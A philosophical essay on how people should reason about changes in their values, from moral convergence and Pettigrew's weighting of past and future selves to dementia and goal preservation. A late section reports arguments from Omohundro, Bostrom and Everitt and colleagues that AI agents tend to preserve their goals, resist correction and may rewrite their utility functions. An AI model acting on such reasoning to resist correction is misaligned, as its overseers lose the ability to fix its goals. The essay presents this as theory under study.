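People already agree that health and prosperity are good, but both are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied desires matter will both want hospitals. With far more advanced technology, the first might aim for a life of unbroken bliss with hardly any desires left, and the second might see little value in such a life. Social pressure also produces agreement. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

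Moorhouse and MacAskill also think that people have reflected too little for their agreement to mean much. They compare it to the closeness of two walkers who have just set out. If the walkers' directions differ by 5 degrees, they are less than a metre apart after 10 metres but nearly 9 miles apart after 100 miles. This assumes that nothing draws the walkers together, whereas under the rule R(w) = 0.5w + 30, each round of reflection halves the gap between any two people. The comparison shows that early agreement need not last, but not whether reflection drives people apart.

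Their main argument covers both moral realism and anti-realism. If there are moral facts, the truth may be so strange that people who learn it don't want to act on it, or so demanding that they avoid learning it. Many people already believe they should give more to charity but don't, and others avoid hearing the arguments for giving. If there are no moral facts, there is no obvious reason for people to reach the same answers on the many details that general principles leave open. Two utilitarians might agree that only happiness matters but disagree about which experiences are the happiest, or which kinds of brain or computer could produce them.

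We also can't rely on what produced past moral progress. Oppressed groups achieved much of it by protesting and organizing. The roughly 200 million chickens that people slaughter every day can't do that, and neither can people who don't yet exist.

However, much moral disagreement comes from disagreement about facts or from errors in reasoning, and Moorhouse and MacAskill expect very capable AI advisers to remove a good deal of it. But people would have to want the advice. For example, you might suspect that after countless years of reflection you would no longer think your partner mattered more than anyone else, but you would probably still buy them a birthday present.

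Great wealth might help too, because people tend to run out of things they want for themselves before they run out of others to help. So far the effect seems weak. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or around 6 percent of what their $16 trillion in wealth would earn at a 5 percent return.

They are more hopeful about partial agreement combined with bargaining. A man who cares about litter can agree to recycle if a woman who cares about recycling stops dropping litter, and both will think the world has improved. A minority with accurate values might make similar deals with a majority that wants other things. But bargaining also allows threats. Someone indifferent to animals could threaten to mistreat them to extort money from someone who cares. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 percent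 of what it could be. After working through these arguments, he puts it at 5 to 10 percent.

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt the common assumption that humans would converge with each other but not with aliens or AIs. They think it more likely that either almost nobody would converge or a wide range of beings would. Shared human preferences are too vague to settle so many details. If humans did agree on those details, something else must have led them to agree, such as the strength of the arguments, and it would probably work on other minds too.

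All of this concerns agreement exact enough to secure most of the value the future could have. They believe only a narrow range of futures would achieve that much. People could agree much less closely and still conclude, after reflection, that it is wrong to bar a couple from marriage because of race.

### Declining to defer

If reflection could lead to several different sets of values, people have to decide how far to commit in advance to whichever one they reach. Gloor contrasts an open-minded strategy of putting off forming convictions until one has learned as much as possible with a conservative strategy of protecting some convictions from the start. He advises nearly everyone against either extreme, but doesn't think any one point between them is right for everybody.

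His main reason is that even the most open-minded person has to make judgement calls before she begins reflecting. If Ines reflects alone for years, loneliness may distort her thinking, and if she takes friends along, she may drift towards their opinions. She has to decide whether she would trust a version of herself with enhanced intelligence. In a comfortable retreat where nobody needs rescuing, she may lose the sense of urgency that made her an altruist. If she is competent to settle these unfamiliar questions in advance, she may also be competent to settle some moral questions, which she has had more practice with.

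The answer may also never become obvious to her. Even with complete information, she might still feel she was making one uncertain judgement after another. Gloor concludes that a person who never commits herself may end up with "under-defined" values, meaning that nothing about her determines what she values. He does not object to that if she understands and accepts the risk.

Gloor pictures the moral options as mountains. If fog hides them, or if several look equally attractive, Ines loses little by exploring further. But if she sees several clearly and already knows which one she wants to climb, going back to open-minded exploration would risk something she cares about, and she can reasonably decline. He compares her to an athlete who trains for marathons, knowing that other people's model of fitness is the sprinter.

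A commenter objected that it can't be safe to form moral convictions while we are still so confused about things like the nature of consciousness, and asked what would stop a later argument from overturning those convictions. Gloor replied that having a conviction means little more than being very confident that you won't change your mind, and that people with convictions occasionally change them.

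A segregationist in 1950 could also have said that he had settled on his values. Gloor thinks an early conviction is more reasonable when a person understands the alternatives well enough to pass for someone who holds them, and few segregationists could have passed for a supporter of interracial marriage. One who could, and who still kept his view, might have had good reason by his own standards to stop reflecting, but that would give an interracial couple no reason to accept a ban on interracial marriage.

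## How to choose when you expect your values to change

Someone who has settled on their values may still face a choice that will change them. Suppose a man prefers to remain childless, but knows from watching his friends become parents that if he adopts a child, he will probably come to value being a parent above almost everything else. People normally choose the option that best serves their values. He has two sets of values to consider, the ones he has now and the ones he would probably have as a parent, and his choice will determine which set he ends up with.

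The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit thought such cases mark a limit of decision theory, the study of rational choice. In *Big Decisions* (2006), she compared decision theory to Newton's physics, which works for middle-sized objects but fails for the very small and the very large. She used the term "rationality base" for the beliefs and desires we draw on when we decide (Oxford University Press blog, 2021). A big decision changes this base crucially and irreversibly. The man can't simply weigh the pros and cons of adopting, because he would be using the outlook that adopting will change.

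L. A. Paul described a further difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person what something is like, which she could not have learned otherwise, and also changes her core preferences. Tasting Vegemite, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience*, probably does only the first. Parenthood, Paul's main example, does both. So the man's values will change, and he may also be unable to tell beforehand how much he will value his new life.

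### Why one set of values is not enough

Your present values can be a poor guide to choices that will affect you after those values have changed, although going by them is the simplest answer. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) gives the example of Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a trip to a theme park when he is ninety, for an extra £50 now. Erik would love the rides today but will probably hate them at ninety.

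Later approval is not a reliable guide either. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) adapts a case from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman in which Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. If she doesn't wait, she will come to love that particular child so much that she will be glad she didn't, but that is a bad reason to conceive now.

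Governments can make the same mistake. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein argued that a government may "nudge" people (steer them by how it presents their options) if they would judge themselves better off afterwards. A government that nudged the childless man into adopting would pass this test easily, because adopting would also change the values he used to judge the nudge.

Sometimes you will later disapprove of your choice whichever option you take. In *Prudence for changing selves*, Bykvist (2006) imagines a woman who will prefer being single if she marries and prefer being married if she stays single. He argues that she should compare how she would feel about each life while leading it, and ignore how she would feel about the life she doesn't lead. Suppose that if she married, she would rate marriage 6 out of 10 and single life 8, and if she stayed single, she would rate single life 3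 and marriage 9. On Bykvist's view, she should ignore the 8 and the 9, compare 6 with 3, and marry, even though she will then wish she had stayed single.

This gives no special weight to what she values today, and Pettigrew objects to a similar proposal for the same reason. According to that proposal, people's values never really change. For example, a man who prefers lemon sorbet on Mondays and chocolate ice cream on Fridays values the pleasure of eating all week, so on Monday he should order chocolate for Friday. To extend this to careers or children, we have to say that people always value getting whatever they prefer at the time. But then a person should accept any change in her preferences, however drastic, if the new ones would be better satisfied than the old. It is hard to see in what sense she values anything now if she would give it up so easily.

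Pettigrew also rejects the idea that people should follow their values about their values. The idea works for Giang, who cares only about serious things but wishes he cared a little more about fun. That wish gives him a reason to spend time with a witty friend. But these higher-order wishes can change too. A woman who is happy not to want children may become a mother who is happy to want them, and she would then need a third level of wishes to decide between the two. Higher-order wishes also have no automatic authority. If Giang's wish conflicts with his love of seriousness, he could resolve the conflict by dropping the wish.

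Finally, he rejects as much too strong the proposal that everyone should use one objectively correct set of values, whatever they happen to want. Even a moral realist can agree, since someone may believe in moral facts about justice without believing in a fact about how much each person should value a quiet evening.

### A decision on behalf of several selves

Pettigrew proposes treating a person as a group whose members are her past, present and future selves. Her present self is in charge for the moment and decides on behalf of them all. She should choose the option *a* with the highest value V(a):

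V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) × Σᵢ αₛᵢuₛᵢ(a)

Here s is one way things might turn out, including how her values develop, and P(s | a) is her current probability of s if she chooses a. The utility uₛᵢ(a) measures how strongly her self at time i values that outcome, and αₛᵢ is the weight she gives that self. In each s, the weights add up to 1.

The probabilities all come from the chooser's present self. Her past, present and future selves all aim to believe what is true, and her present beliefs already take account of what she knows about her past and future opinions. But these selves may want different things, so a future self could fairly complain if the utilities reflected only her present wishes.

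Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who has to choose between training for the police and becoming a conservation officer. She likes some independence at work, and the police would give her very little. But people's values tend to adapt to their jobs, so she expects to care more about conformity if she joins.

Suppose her present self gives police work 4 and conservation work 7. If she joins the police, her later self will give police work 8. If she chooses conservation, her values will stay as they are. Ignoring her past selves, let w be the weight of her present self:

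Police: 4w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 4w

Conservation: 7w + 7(1 − w) = 7

Police work is the better choice only if w is below 0.25. If Aneri counted only how she will feel about each job while doing it, w would be 0 and she would join the police.

But she can't be sure that her values will adapt. Suppose she thinks there is a 60 percent chance that they will, and that if they don't, her later self will still give police work 4. Her later self's expected score for police work is then 6.4 (0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 4), so police work scores lower than conservation whatever the weights are. Police work can score higher only if the change in her values is more than 75 percent likely.

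### Setting the weights

Equal weights give the present self very little influence, though they may seem fair. If Aneri counts this year as one self and each of the next thirty years as another, her present self gets about 3 percent of the weight, and she joins the police.

Weighting present and future values equally can also reward people for accepting things they ought to oppose. Suppose a campaigner can reduce an injustice slightly, an outcome she would score 4 both now and later. She could instead teach herself to approve of the injustice, an outcome she scores 2 now but would score 10 afterwards. The second option averages 6, so under equal weighting she should choose it.

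Pettigrew finds such conclusions monstrous in some cases and merely weak-willed in others. He suggests giving more weight to selves who share many of the present self's memories and beliefs, or whose values are similar to hers. The campaigner can then largely discount a self who approves of injustice. But he says only that she might reasonably consider weighting her selves this way, because he thinks rationality itself puts hardly any limits on the weights.

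Past selves may have a claim too. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it strange for someone to base a decision partly on what he wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew replies in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a post for Open for Debate, that we may owe our past selves something if we benefit from their sacrifices. Suppose a woman wanted for years to be a musician and worked nights to save for it, but has recently lost interest and wants to study physics. If those savings will pay for her degree, it seems less strange for her to give some thought to what they were for, though Pettigrew doesn't say how much.

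### Putting two selves on one scale

Aneri's calculation also assumes that her two selves use the same scale. If they don't, averaging their scores is like averaging a Celsius temperature with a Fahrenheit one. If her later self's 8 is worth only 6 on her present scale, police work can never have the higher average.

Decision theorists usually measure how much someone values an outcome by the risks she would take for it. They might score her best possible outcome 10 and her worst 0. If she is indifferent between police work and a gamble with a 40 percent chance of the best outcome and a 60 percent chance of the worst, police work gets 4. But these scores only compare her values with each other. We can't assume that every self's best and worst outcomes are equally good and bad. Under that assumption, as Pettigrew points out, a man who keeps imagining more horrible tortures would raise his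 score for a lemon ice cream without valuing it any more than before.

Aneri could instead try to imagine being her later self and compare the two points of view directly. But this is hardest for people whose values will change a great deal, and they need the comparison most.

Pettigrew's solution is to compare differences in value. Aneri might judge that the value she places on being a police officer will rise by as much as the difference she now sees between working near home and working two hours away. If she now scores police work at 4 and that difference is 4 points, her later score for police work is 8 on her present scale. A second judgement of this kind, about another outcome, would fix the rest of her later scale.

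Making these comparisons is easier than measuring the absolute strength of one's desires. But Aneri can only guess at them when she has to choose, because she will be in the best position to make them after she has joined the police and can remember how she used to feel.

### Can anyone know what she will value?

Paul thinks that even guessing how much you will value a transformative experience is a problem. A person can estimate how much he will enjoy chocolate ice cream because he has eaten it before and can imagine eating it again. He can't do this for parenthood before he has a child, so he doesn't know one of the values he needs to decide whether to have one.

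Harman replies that people can learn something about parenthood beforehand, for example by looking after a much younger sibling. Paul answers that if this taught Harman what being a parent is like, becoming a parent would not be transformative for her. This answer preserves Paul's definition of a transformative experience, but it also means that fewer real choices meet it.

Pettigrew treats the unknown value like any other uncertainty, such as whether it will rain. Suppose the childless man learns that 10 percent of parents give parenthood a score of 10, 60 percent give it 3, and 30 percent give it −12. If he has no reason to think he is unusual, his expected score is −0.8:

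(0.1 × 10) + (0.6 × 3) + (0.3 × −12) = −0.8

He can compare this with the value of remaining childless without knowing what parenthood is like.

Paul objects that someone who decides this way isn't really making the choice for himself, because the figures are about other people. Pettigrew replies that the man consults other parents to find out how he would feel. That is different from taking the majority's view on a moral question because he lacks the courage to trust his own. Paul proposes instead that he ask only whether he wants to discover what the new life is like. But this leaves out nearly everything else he cares about, including whether adopting a child would do any good.

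Sarah Moss worries instead that such statistics rarely give a person knowledge of her own chances. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, half of all people who give birth describe it as miraculous, but only 10 percent of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who may decline one therefore doesn't know that her own chance is 50 percent. Moss thinks that when the stakes are high, people should act only on probabilities they know.

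Pettigrew answers that the woman can include this uncertainty in her estimate. If 60 percent of those who have an epidural call the birth miraculous, compared with 10 percent of those who don't, and she is equally likely to have one or not, her chance of finding it miraculous is 35 percent (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1). She may have overlooked other relevant differences, but if that ruled out acting on an estimate, doctors could hardly ever choose a treatment. This reply seems right to me, though the estimate is only as reliable as the testimony behind it, and parents who regret having children may not admit it.

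### Do people expect too little change?

Aneri expects her values to change, but Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson argue in *The End of History Illusion* (2013) that most people greatly underestimate how much theirs will. They surveyed more than 19,000 adults aged 18 to 68, mostly recruited through the website of a French television show. In the study of values, 2,717 people rated the importance of ten of Schwartz's values. Some then rated them again as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to in ten years.

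The researchers compared how much people expected to change over the next ten years with how much people ten years older remembered changing over the past ten. For example, they compared the forecasts of 30-year-olds with the memories of 40-year-olds. The younger people consistently expected less change than the older people remembered. The gap was smaller at older ages but still present among people over fifty.

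In another study, 170 people said what they would pay to see a concert. The average was $129 among those who imagined seeing their current favourite band in ten years, and $80 among those who imagined a concert in the coming week by the band that was their favourite ten years ago. Quoidbach and colleagues conclude that people overpay for future chances to indulge their present tastes.

*"The end of history illusion" illusion* (Jarrett, 2013) raised several objections. People may misremember how much they have changed. The concert comparison is unfair, because fans of an old favourite may have disliked its later albums or already seen it many times. People may also expect to change without knowing in which direction. A woman who rates security 4 today and thinks 3 and 5 are equally likely in ten years could sensibly forecast another 4, and the study would count her as expecting no change.

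Quoidbach and colleagues had anticipated the last objection. They asked another 1,163 people simply how much they had changed, or would change, as a person, and the gap remained. They had also compared people's memories of their personalities with data from a panel whose members had their personalities measured twice, about nine years apart. On a scale where a higher number means less change, the panel's two measurements scored 0.52. Remembered and current personality scored 0.51, while predicted and current personality scored 0.65. People therefore seemed to remember their past personalities accurately but to underestimate how much they would change.

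That check is weaker than it looks because passing moods and careless answers lower the agreement between the two measurements, as they do in the panels on values. But someone who rates her present and future selves in one sitting is in the same mood for both, so some of the gap between 0.52 and 0.65 could appear even if people forecast their lasting changes perfectly. The researchers made no such check for values.

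The best way to test whether people underestimate how much they will change is to record their forecasts and compare them with what happens later. Researchers have done this in an American panel for life satisfaction, which is not a value but raises the same question. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, found that people changed more than they had predicted. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, found a similar result in the same panel. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average change was 0.97 points, and the average predicted change was 0.82. But only 36 percent of individuals had predicted too little change, while 38 percent were accurate and 26 percent had predicted too much.

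Both findings can be true, because a minority who are badly wrong can raise the average error. The direction of the error also varied with age. People in their thirties, forties and fifties tended to expect more improvement than they got, while people in their seventies tended to expect more decline than they got.

The evidence that people underestimate changes in their values is suggestive but not strong. Adults' values are fairly stable, so people can often reasonably expect theirs to be much the same after an ordinary decade. That forecast is less reliable for a decade that begins with adopting a child or emigrating, and these studies did not look at such decades separately.

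### When the weights decide everything

Even with perfect forecasts, people have to choose the weights. The philosopher Susanne Burri (2022), in her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that the weights almost entirely determine the decision. She discusses Pettigrew's example of Fernando, who can sign a binding agreement to give 10 percent of his pension to effective charities. He wants to sign now, but he knows that when he retires, he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets.

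Suppose Fernando now gives the donation 8 and the portraits 5, and will later give them 3 and 9. With w again as the weight of the present self:

Donation: 8w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 5w

Portraits: 5w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 4w

He should sign if w is more than two-thirds. Pettigrew thinks he should sign, and Pettigrew's advice to favour selves with similar values supports a high w.

Burri then reverses the case with Fernanda, who wants portraits now and knows she will prefer charity when she retires. If we swap the two labels in the calculation, the same w that commits Fernando to charity commits Fernanda to portraits. Burri thinks it would be at least reasonable for Fernanda to give more weight to her later values because they are morally better. Pettigrew's rule allows this, since it allows almost any weights. But the rule doesn't help Fernanda decide, because she has to settle which values deserve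 more weight before she can use it.

Burri still recommends the book to anyone who wants practical guidance, because she doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better. I think the rule is a little more useful than her example suggests. Aneri learned from it that she can stop worrying about the weights if her values are less than 75 percent likely to adapt to police work. The rule helps most when every weighting a person would seriously consider gives the same answer.

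### The nobleman's promise

Fernando binds himself by signing a contract, but Derek Parfit's example of a Russian nobleman, retold by Pettigrew with names, involves a second person. Pyotr, a young socialist in the nineteenth century, will inherit vast estates when his father dies. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants who farm it, and only his wife, Anna, can cancel it. He has seen other young socialists lose their ideals, so he makes her promise not to cancel it even if he later asks her to. When his father dies years later, Pyotr no longer believes in socialism and asks Anna to cancel the document.

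Parfit thinks Anna should refuse. This is puzzling because someone who has received a promise can normally release the person who made it. Parfit argues that the older Pyotr is, in a sense that matters ethically, a different person from the young man to whom Anna made the promise, so he cannot release her from it, just as a man could not release his father from a promise made to his mother.

We can test this explanation by reversing the case, as Burri did with Fernando. Suppose young Pyotr is a conservative who fears he will become a socialist, and Anna promises never to let him give the land away. When he is fifty, he begs her to let the peasants have it. If the older man can't release her, she is as bound as in the original case. I suspect many people who wanted her to refuse in that case would want her to give in here. Parfit could say that the promise still binds her but the peasants'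 needs outweigh it. Even so, our sympathy with the young socialist probably explains part of our reaction to the original case.

It also matters why Pyotr changed his mind. He may have learned that moneylenders would take the land from the peasants within a year. The young Pyotr would have changed his plan too if he had known this, so his values may not have changed, and Anna would be serving the purpose of her promise by cancelling the document. If he has just grown fond of being rich, she has no such reason to cancel it. She may find it hard to tell which has happened, because a man who has grown fond of being rich will be quick to believe that moneylenders would take the land.

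### When illness changes what someone values

Pyotr could foresee the change and give Anna instructions, but many people with dementia left none about the things they later stop caring about, so others have to decide for them. *Remaining True to Ourselves* (Franklin-Hall, 2024) discusses two everyday cases. Mr. Amato is fairly content in a care home, where he wanders about half-dressed and has little privacy in his room. He doesn't seem to mind, but his children know that he used to think privacy and propriety essential to a dignified life. Ms. Bell happily gives family heirlooms to her neighbours, although keeping them in the family used to mean a great deal to her.

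The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser holds that only a patient's present capacities and concerns can determine his interests. On her view, if Mr. Amato can no longer care about privacy, the lack of it does him no harm. Ronald Dworkin disagreed. He thought that besides wanting pleasant experiences, people have an interest in living the kind of life they judge to be good. He concluded that once someone can no longer form a view of his life as a whole, we should go by the view he used to have.

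Dworkin's condition would take authority away from many patients who still have clear opinions about smaller matters. Agnieszka Jaworska therefore proposed a weaker condition. She argued that a patient has values if she can still say what is good about something and recognise that she might be wrong. In Jaworska's view, we should then treat the patient like anyone else whose values have changed. Jaworska later weakened the condition further, requiring only the ability to care about something.

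Franklin-Hall objects to giving all the authority to either a person's past values or her present ones. For each value, he asks whether she can still understand what she used to value and why. If she can, she is responsible for having given it up, and we should accept that she has changed her mind. If she can't, her earlier view still stands as her last real judgment on the matter, although the simpler things she cares about now also count.

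When Ms. Bell's daughter, Claire, reminds her how much the heirlooms used to matter, Ms. Bell tends to make a joke and change the subject. She could be politely refusing to argue, or hiding that she can no longer follow what Claire is saying. Claire might ask her for the story of one particular clock. If Ms. Bell can explain what it meant to her own mother and still wants the neighbour to have it, then on Franklin-Hall's view she has revised her value. If she can't remember the story, Claire has a reason to keep the clock in the family and find her mother something else to give away.

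Dresser could ask what good this does Ms. Bell, who will never appreciate it. The answer depends on whether something can be good or bad for a person without affecting how her life feels to her. Most philosophers think this idea at least makes sense. For example, a man whose friends secretly despise him may be worse off even if he never finds out. Someone who rejects the idea will find little reason to protect Ms. Bell's former values for her sake.

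If closeness to the present self determines how much a past self counts, as Pettigrew suggests, Ms. Bell's former values lose weight as her illness takes away the memories and concerns that connect her to them. Franklin-Hall's view instead gives Claire a reason to keep respecting those values, because Ms. Bell's loss of understanding prevents her from revising them. In Mr. Amato's case the disagreement may not matter much in practice, since the staff could help him dress and close his door without making him less content.

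## Reasons to keep one's values fixed, and their limits

Nearly any agent with a purpose may have a reason to keep its values fixed, as the young Pyotr tried to do when he made his wife promise to protect his ideals from his later self. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that agents will tend to protect their present values because they use those values to judge the future. Both were writing about AI, but this argument for goal preservation assumes so little about the agent that it also applies to people.

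### Why a change looks like a loss

Judith runs a village library and wants to get people to read. Next year she will have £1,000 to spend. If her values stay the same, she will buy books and gain 40 readers. If she comes to care more about village parties, she will hold one and gain 5 readers. Judged by her current values, the change would be a loss of 35 readers.

To put this generally, let U(a) be how well an option *a* serves her present values. Let x be the option that serves them best, and y the option she would choose if her values had changed. Since y was one of the options that x beat or equalled:

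U(x) ≥ U(y)

The new values can never do better than the old ones by this measure, and they do as well only if they happen to lead Judith to an equally good option. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the extreme case of an agent that loves books until someone gives it the goal of burning them. The argument applies only to what an agent values for its own sake. If audiobooks would win more readers than books, for example, Judith should be glad to switch.

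The argument depends on the premise that she judges both futures by her present values. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves this for agents that can rewrite their own goals. In its example, a chess-playing program finds a command that would change its goal so that every outcome counts as a perfect score. If the program rates the future by the goals it will have then, it will use the command. If it rates the future by its present goal but overlooks how the command would affect its later moves, it will be indifferent. It will refuse only if it foresees those effects and judges them by its present goal, because using the command would make it win fewer games. A person who gives some weight to what her later selves will want, as Pettigrew allows, has dropped part of the premise.

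Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that an agent who abandons a goal makes no mistake about means and ends. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She will lose interest overnight unless she presses a button that preserves her goal, and she doesn't press it. She paints on the first day, as her goal requires, and stops on the second. By then she no longer has the goal, so she isn't failing to pursue it.

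A critic of the paper answers that Marian makes a mistake when she decides not to press the button, because at that moment she wants a blue wall and knows she won't get one without pressing it. The authors reply that she will never fail at a goal she still has.

Whether a person has reason to preserve a desire seems to depend on the kind of desire it is. People want some things only on the condition that they will still want them later. A man who wants cake tomorrow usually wants it only if he still feels like cake, so he loses nothing if the desire goes away. But a father who wants his daughter to be safe wants this even if he stops caring about her, and he would be horrified by a pill that made him stop. Goal preservation is a good argument for keeping desires like the father's, and most moral values are of that kind.

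### When present values recommend a change

The derivation needs four further conditions. Judith's values must be complete and known to her, and none of them can be about her own growth. Her two possible future selves must be equally able and well informed. Other people must not react to which values she has. If any of these conditions fails, she may have reason, by her present values, to change them.

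People seldom know exactly what they value, and Bostrom suggests that this is often why they seem happy to let their values drift. Suppose Judith is 60 percent confident that she cares about reading itself and 40 percent confident that she cares about the company the library gives to lonely people. Committing to reading now gives her a 60 percent chance of protecting what she really cares about, so she does better to wait if a few more years at the library would give her an 80 percent chance of finding out. If there is no answer yet because her values are incomplete, they give her no reason to object to whichever way she fills the gap.

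An agent that mistakes its current guess for its final goal can do a great deal of harm. Everitt and colleagues point out that if an agent's goals are supposed to change as it learns, but it judges the future by its current goals, it will have an incentive to stop learning. It will also resist correction if its designers gave it the wrong goals. A person who treats her values at eighteen as final is likely to resist learning and correction in much the same way.

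Values about one's own growth are an even clearer exception. In one of Bostrom's cases, an agent wants to become motivated by compassion. It would fail at this if it kept its other goals exactly as they are. People may also want to revise some of their conflicting goals.

Ability matters because the derivation compares two selves with the same options. Suppose the county offers Judith a job in which she would also come to care about school sports and give reading only half her attention. With the county's budget, she could produce 200 new readers a year if she gave reading her full attention, so she might produce 100 with half, which is more than the 40 she gains at the library. By her present values she should take the job, even though it will dilute them.

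Information can have a similar effect. If Judith talks to hundreds of readers and later disagrees with her present self, she may have noticed something, or she may only have grown tired.

An agent can benefit from changing its values if others treat it better as a result. A merchant who cares only about money will break a promise when it pays, so partners who can see this won't deal with him. If he came to value keeping his word for its own sake, and they could tell, he might end up richer. Omohundro mentions a harsher version, in which an agent comes to value revenge, even when taking it harms the agent, and lets others know so that they leave it alone. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) notes that even becoming more rational, which helps with almost any goal, can backfire if others treat the agent worse because of it.

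*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes the most extreme case, in which an AI that wants only to make paperclips meets a stronger AI that can read its goals and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. The first AI works out that obeying will lead to more paperclips than refusing, so it stops caring about paperclips. People can't read each other's values as reliably, so someone under pressure can usually pretend to change. But the pretence may become sincere, as the Mormons' change of mind about polygamy suggests.

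Judith's inequality therefore shows that, other things being equal, a change of values involves a loss by her present values, but not that the loss is always worth avoiding.

### Paying twice for the same ticket

A second argument for stability is that people who change their minds can lose money and gain nothing. Omohundro describes someone who prefers being in Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. He will drive in circles, using up time and fuel. His preferences are inconsistent at a single moment, but preferences that are consistent at each moment can also be costly if they reverse over time.

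Pettigrew gives the example of a friend with spare tickets to two musicals, *Hamilton* and *In the Heights*. The prices here are invented:

| Time | What you prefer | What the friend offers | What you do | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | *Hamilton* | *In the Heights* free, or *Hamilton* for £5 | Buy *Hamilton* | £5 |
| Afternoon | *In the Heights* | A swap for £5 | Swap | £10 |

You end up at *In the Heights*, which you could have seen for free. Some economists and philosophers conclude that preferences that reverse in this way are irrational.

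Pettigrew disagrees. You have no particular reason to expect a friend who makes exactly these offers, and no other set of preferences would have served you better in every situation. If you had wanted *In the Heights* all day, you would have saved £10. But if the friend had offered a choice only in the morning, that preference would have led you to pick the show you actually liked less at the time.

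He contrasts this with inconsistent beliefs. Someone may be 90 percent sure that Andi is under five feet tall but only 40 percent sure that Andi is under six feet. A bookmaker can exploit that person, and some other set of beliefs would do better on average across all the bets they might face, whatever Andi's height. The comparison works because the person wants money throughout. When preferences change, the morning self and the afternoon self disagree about what counts as doing better.

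You could also protect yourself without changing your preferences. If you foresee in the morning that you will want to swap, you know that paying £5 for *Hamilton* would be a waste, and you can take the free ticket instead.

The argument does identify a real problem, because people can lose in this way without meeting a cunning trader. A man who trains for six years as a priest, leaves, and then trains as a lawyer has had to train twice. This is a reason not to commit heavily to a value you expect to lose, and not to change back and forth. It is only a weak objection to a single change made for good reasons. A slaveholder who bought people and later paid to free them could have avoided both expenses by never buying them, but this doesn't mean he should have kept his old values.

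### Gandhi and the pill

Even if each change of values is acceptable, a series of them may lead somewhere terrible. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander illustrates this in his 2012 post *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*. Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would make him a murderer. As a pacifist, he doesn't want the deaths that would follow, so he refuses, which is an example of goal preservation.

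Now suppose the pill would reduce his reluctance to kill by only 1 percent. A man with 99 percent of Gandhi's pacifism is still very unlikely to hurt anyone, and the million dollars could save many lives. Gandhi might reasonably decide to take five such pills and stop at 95 percent. But the man who decides about the sixth pill has only 95 percent of Gandhi's pacifism, and he would be comfortable with 90. If each version accepts a loss of five points and no more, the slide goes:

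100 → 95 → 90 → 85 → … → 0

After 100 pills, Gandhi has $100 million and no objection to murder. Each version of him accepted only a small change, but the original Gandhi would have refused the series as a whole.

Alexander recommends that Gandhi set a fixed limit in advance. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valued possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. Alexander calls such a limit a Schelling fence, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people settle on options that stand out. Alexander uses the same method to stop playing a computer game at night. Ten more minutes always seems worth it, so he commits to stopping at midnight. At midnight, he treats the choice as one between keeping the limit and having none.

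Gandhi could also refuse the first pill because he expects that taking it would lead him to take them all. Refusing is safer, but it gives up $5 million he could have spent saving lives. Whether he should refuse depends on how much he trusts the fence, which his later self will want to move.

Fixed limits work better for conduct than for values because it is easier to tell when they have been crossed. A person can tell whether she has lied under oath, but not whether she has become 5 percent less honest. Limiting how much one's values can change also blocks improvement as firmly as decline. A segregationist who swore never to become more than slightly friendlier to his Black neighbours would have ruled out one of the best changes he could have made.

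How often people slide like this is also unclear. In the panel studies, adults' lasting drift was small on average, and most such drift does not come from being rewarded for each step. The danger is greater in a firm or sect that rewards people for going a little further every month. Someone who joins one has good reason to list beforehand what she will never do, and to show the list to a friend outside the group.

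### Working towards a value one can't yet see

All these arguments assume that a person judges other values by the ones she holds now. Agnes Callard, who thinks people change most deeply by adding to their values, describes a kind of change that doesn't fit this assumption, which she calls aspiration. Suppose Tessa signs up for a class on classical music. Most classical music sounds the same to her, but she suspects that she is missing something and wants to learn to hear it.

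It is hard to say what reason Tessa has. If she valued the music as a devoted listener does, she wouldn't need the class. Wanting a good mark would explain why she attends, but not why she keeps listening after the exam. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, Callard explains why such a change can seem impossible. If Tessa's present values control what she does, it is unclear how she could arrive at a new one. If they don't, she doesn't seem fully responsible for what she does.

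Callard's solution, in *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), is that Tessa acts on a value she knows she grasps only imperfectly. Part of her reason is something she can appreciate now, such as a passage that moved her or her teacher's obvious delight. The other part is the fuller value she expects to understand later. Callard calls this a proleptic reason, one that anticipates a value the person does not yet fully have.

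Tessa's case differs from the big decisions that Ullmann-Margalit and Paul discussed. According to *Aspiration* in The Philosophers' Magazine, their accounts allow that a person could decide once to be changed and then have the change happen to her. Tessa changes herself through months of effort, and her reasons become clearer as she goes. Unlike Judith, she never chooses between two finished future selves.

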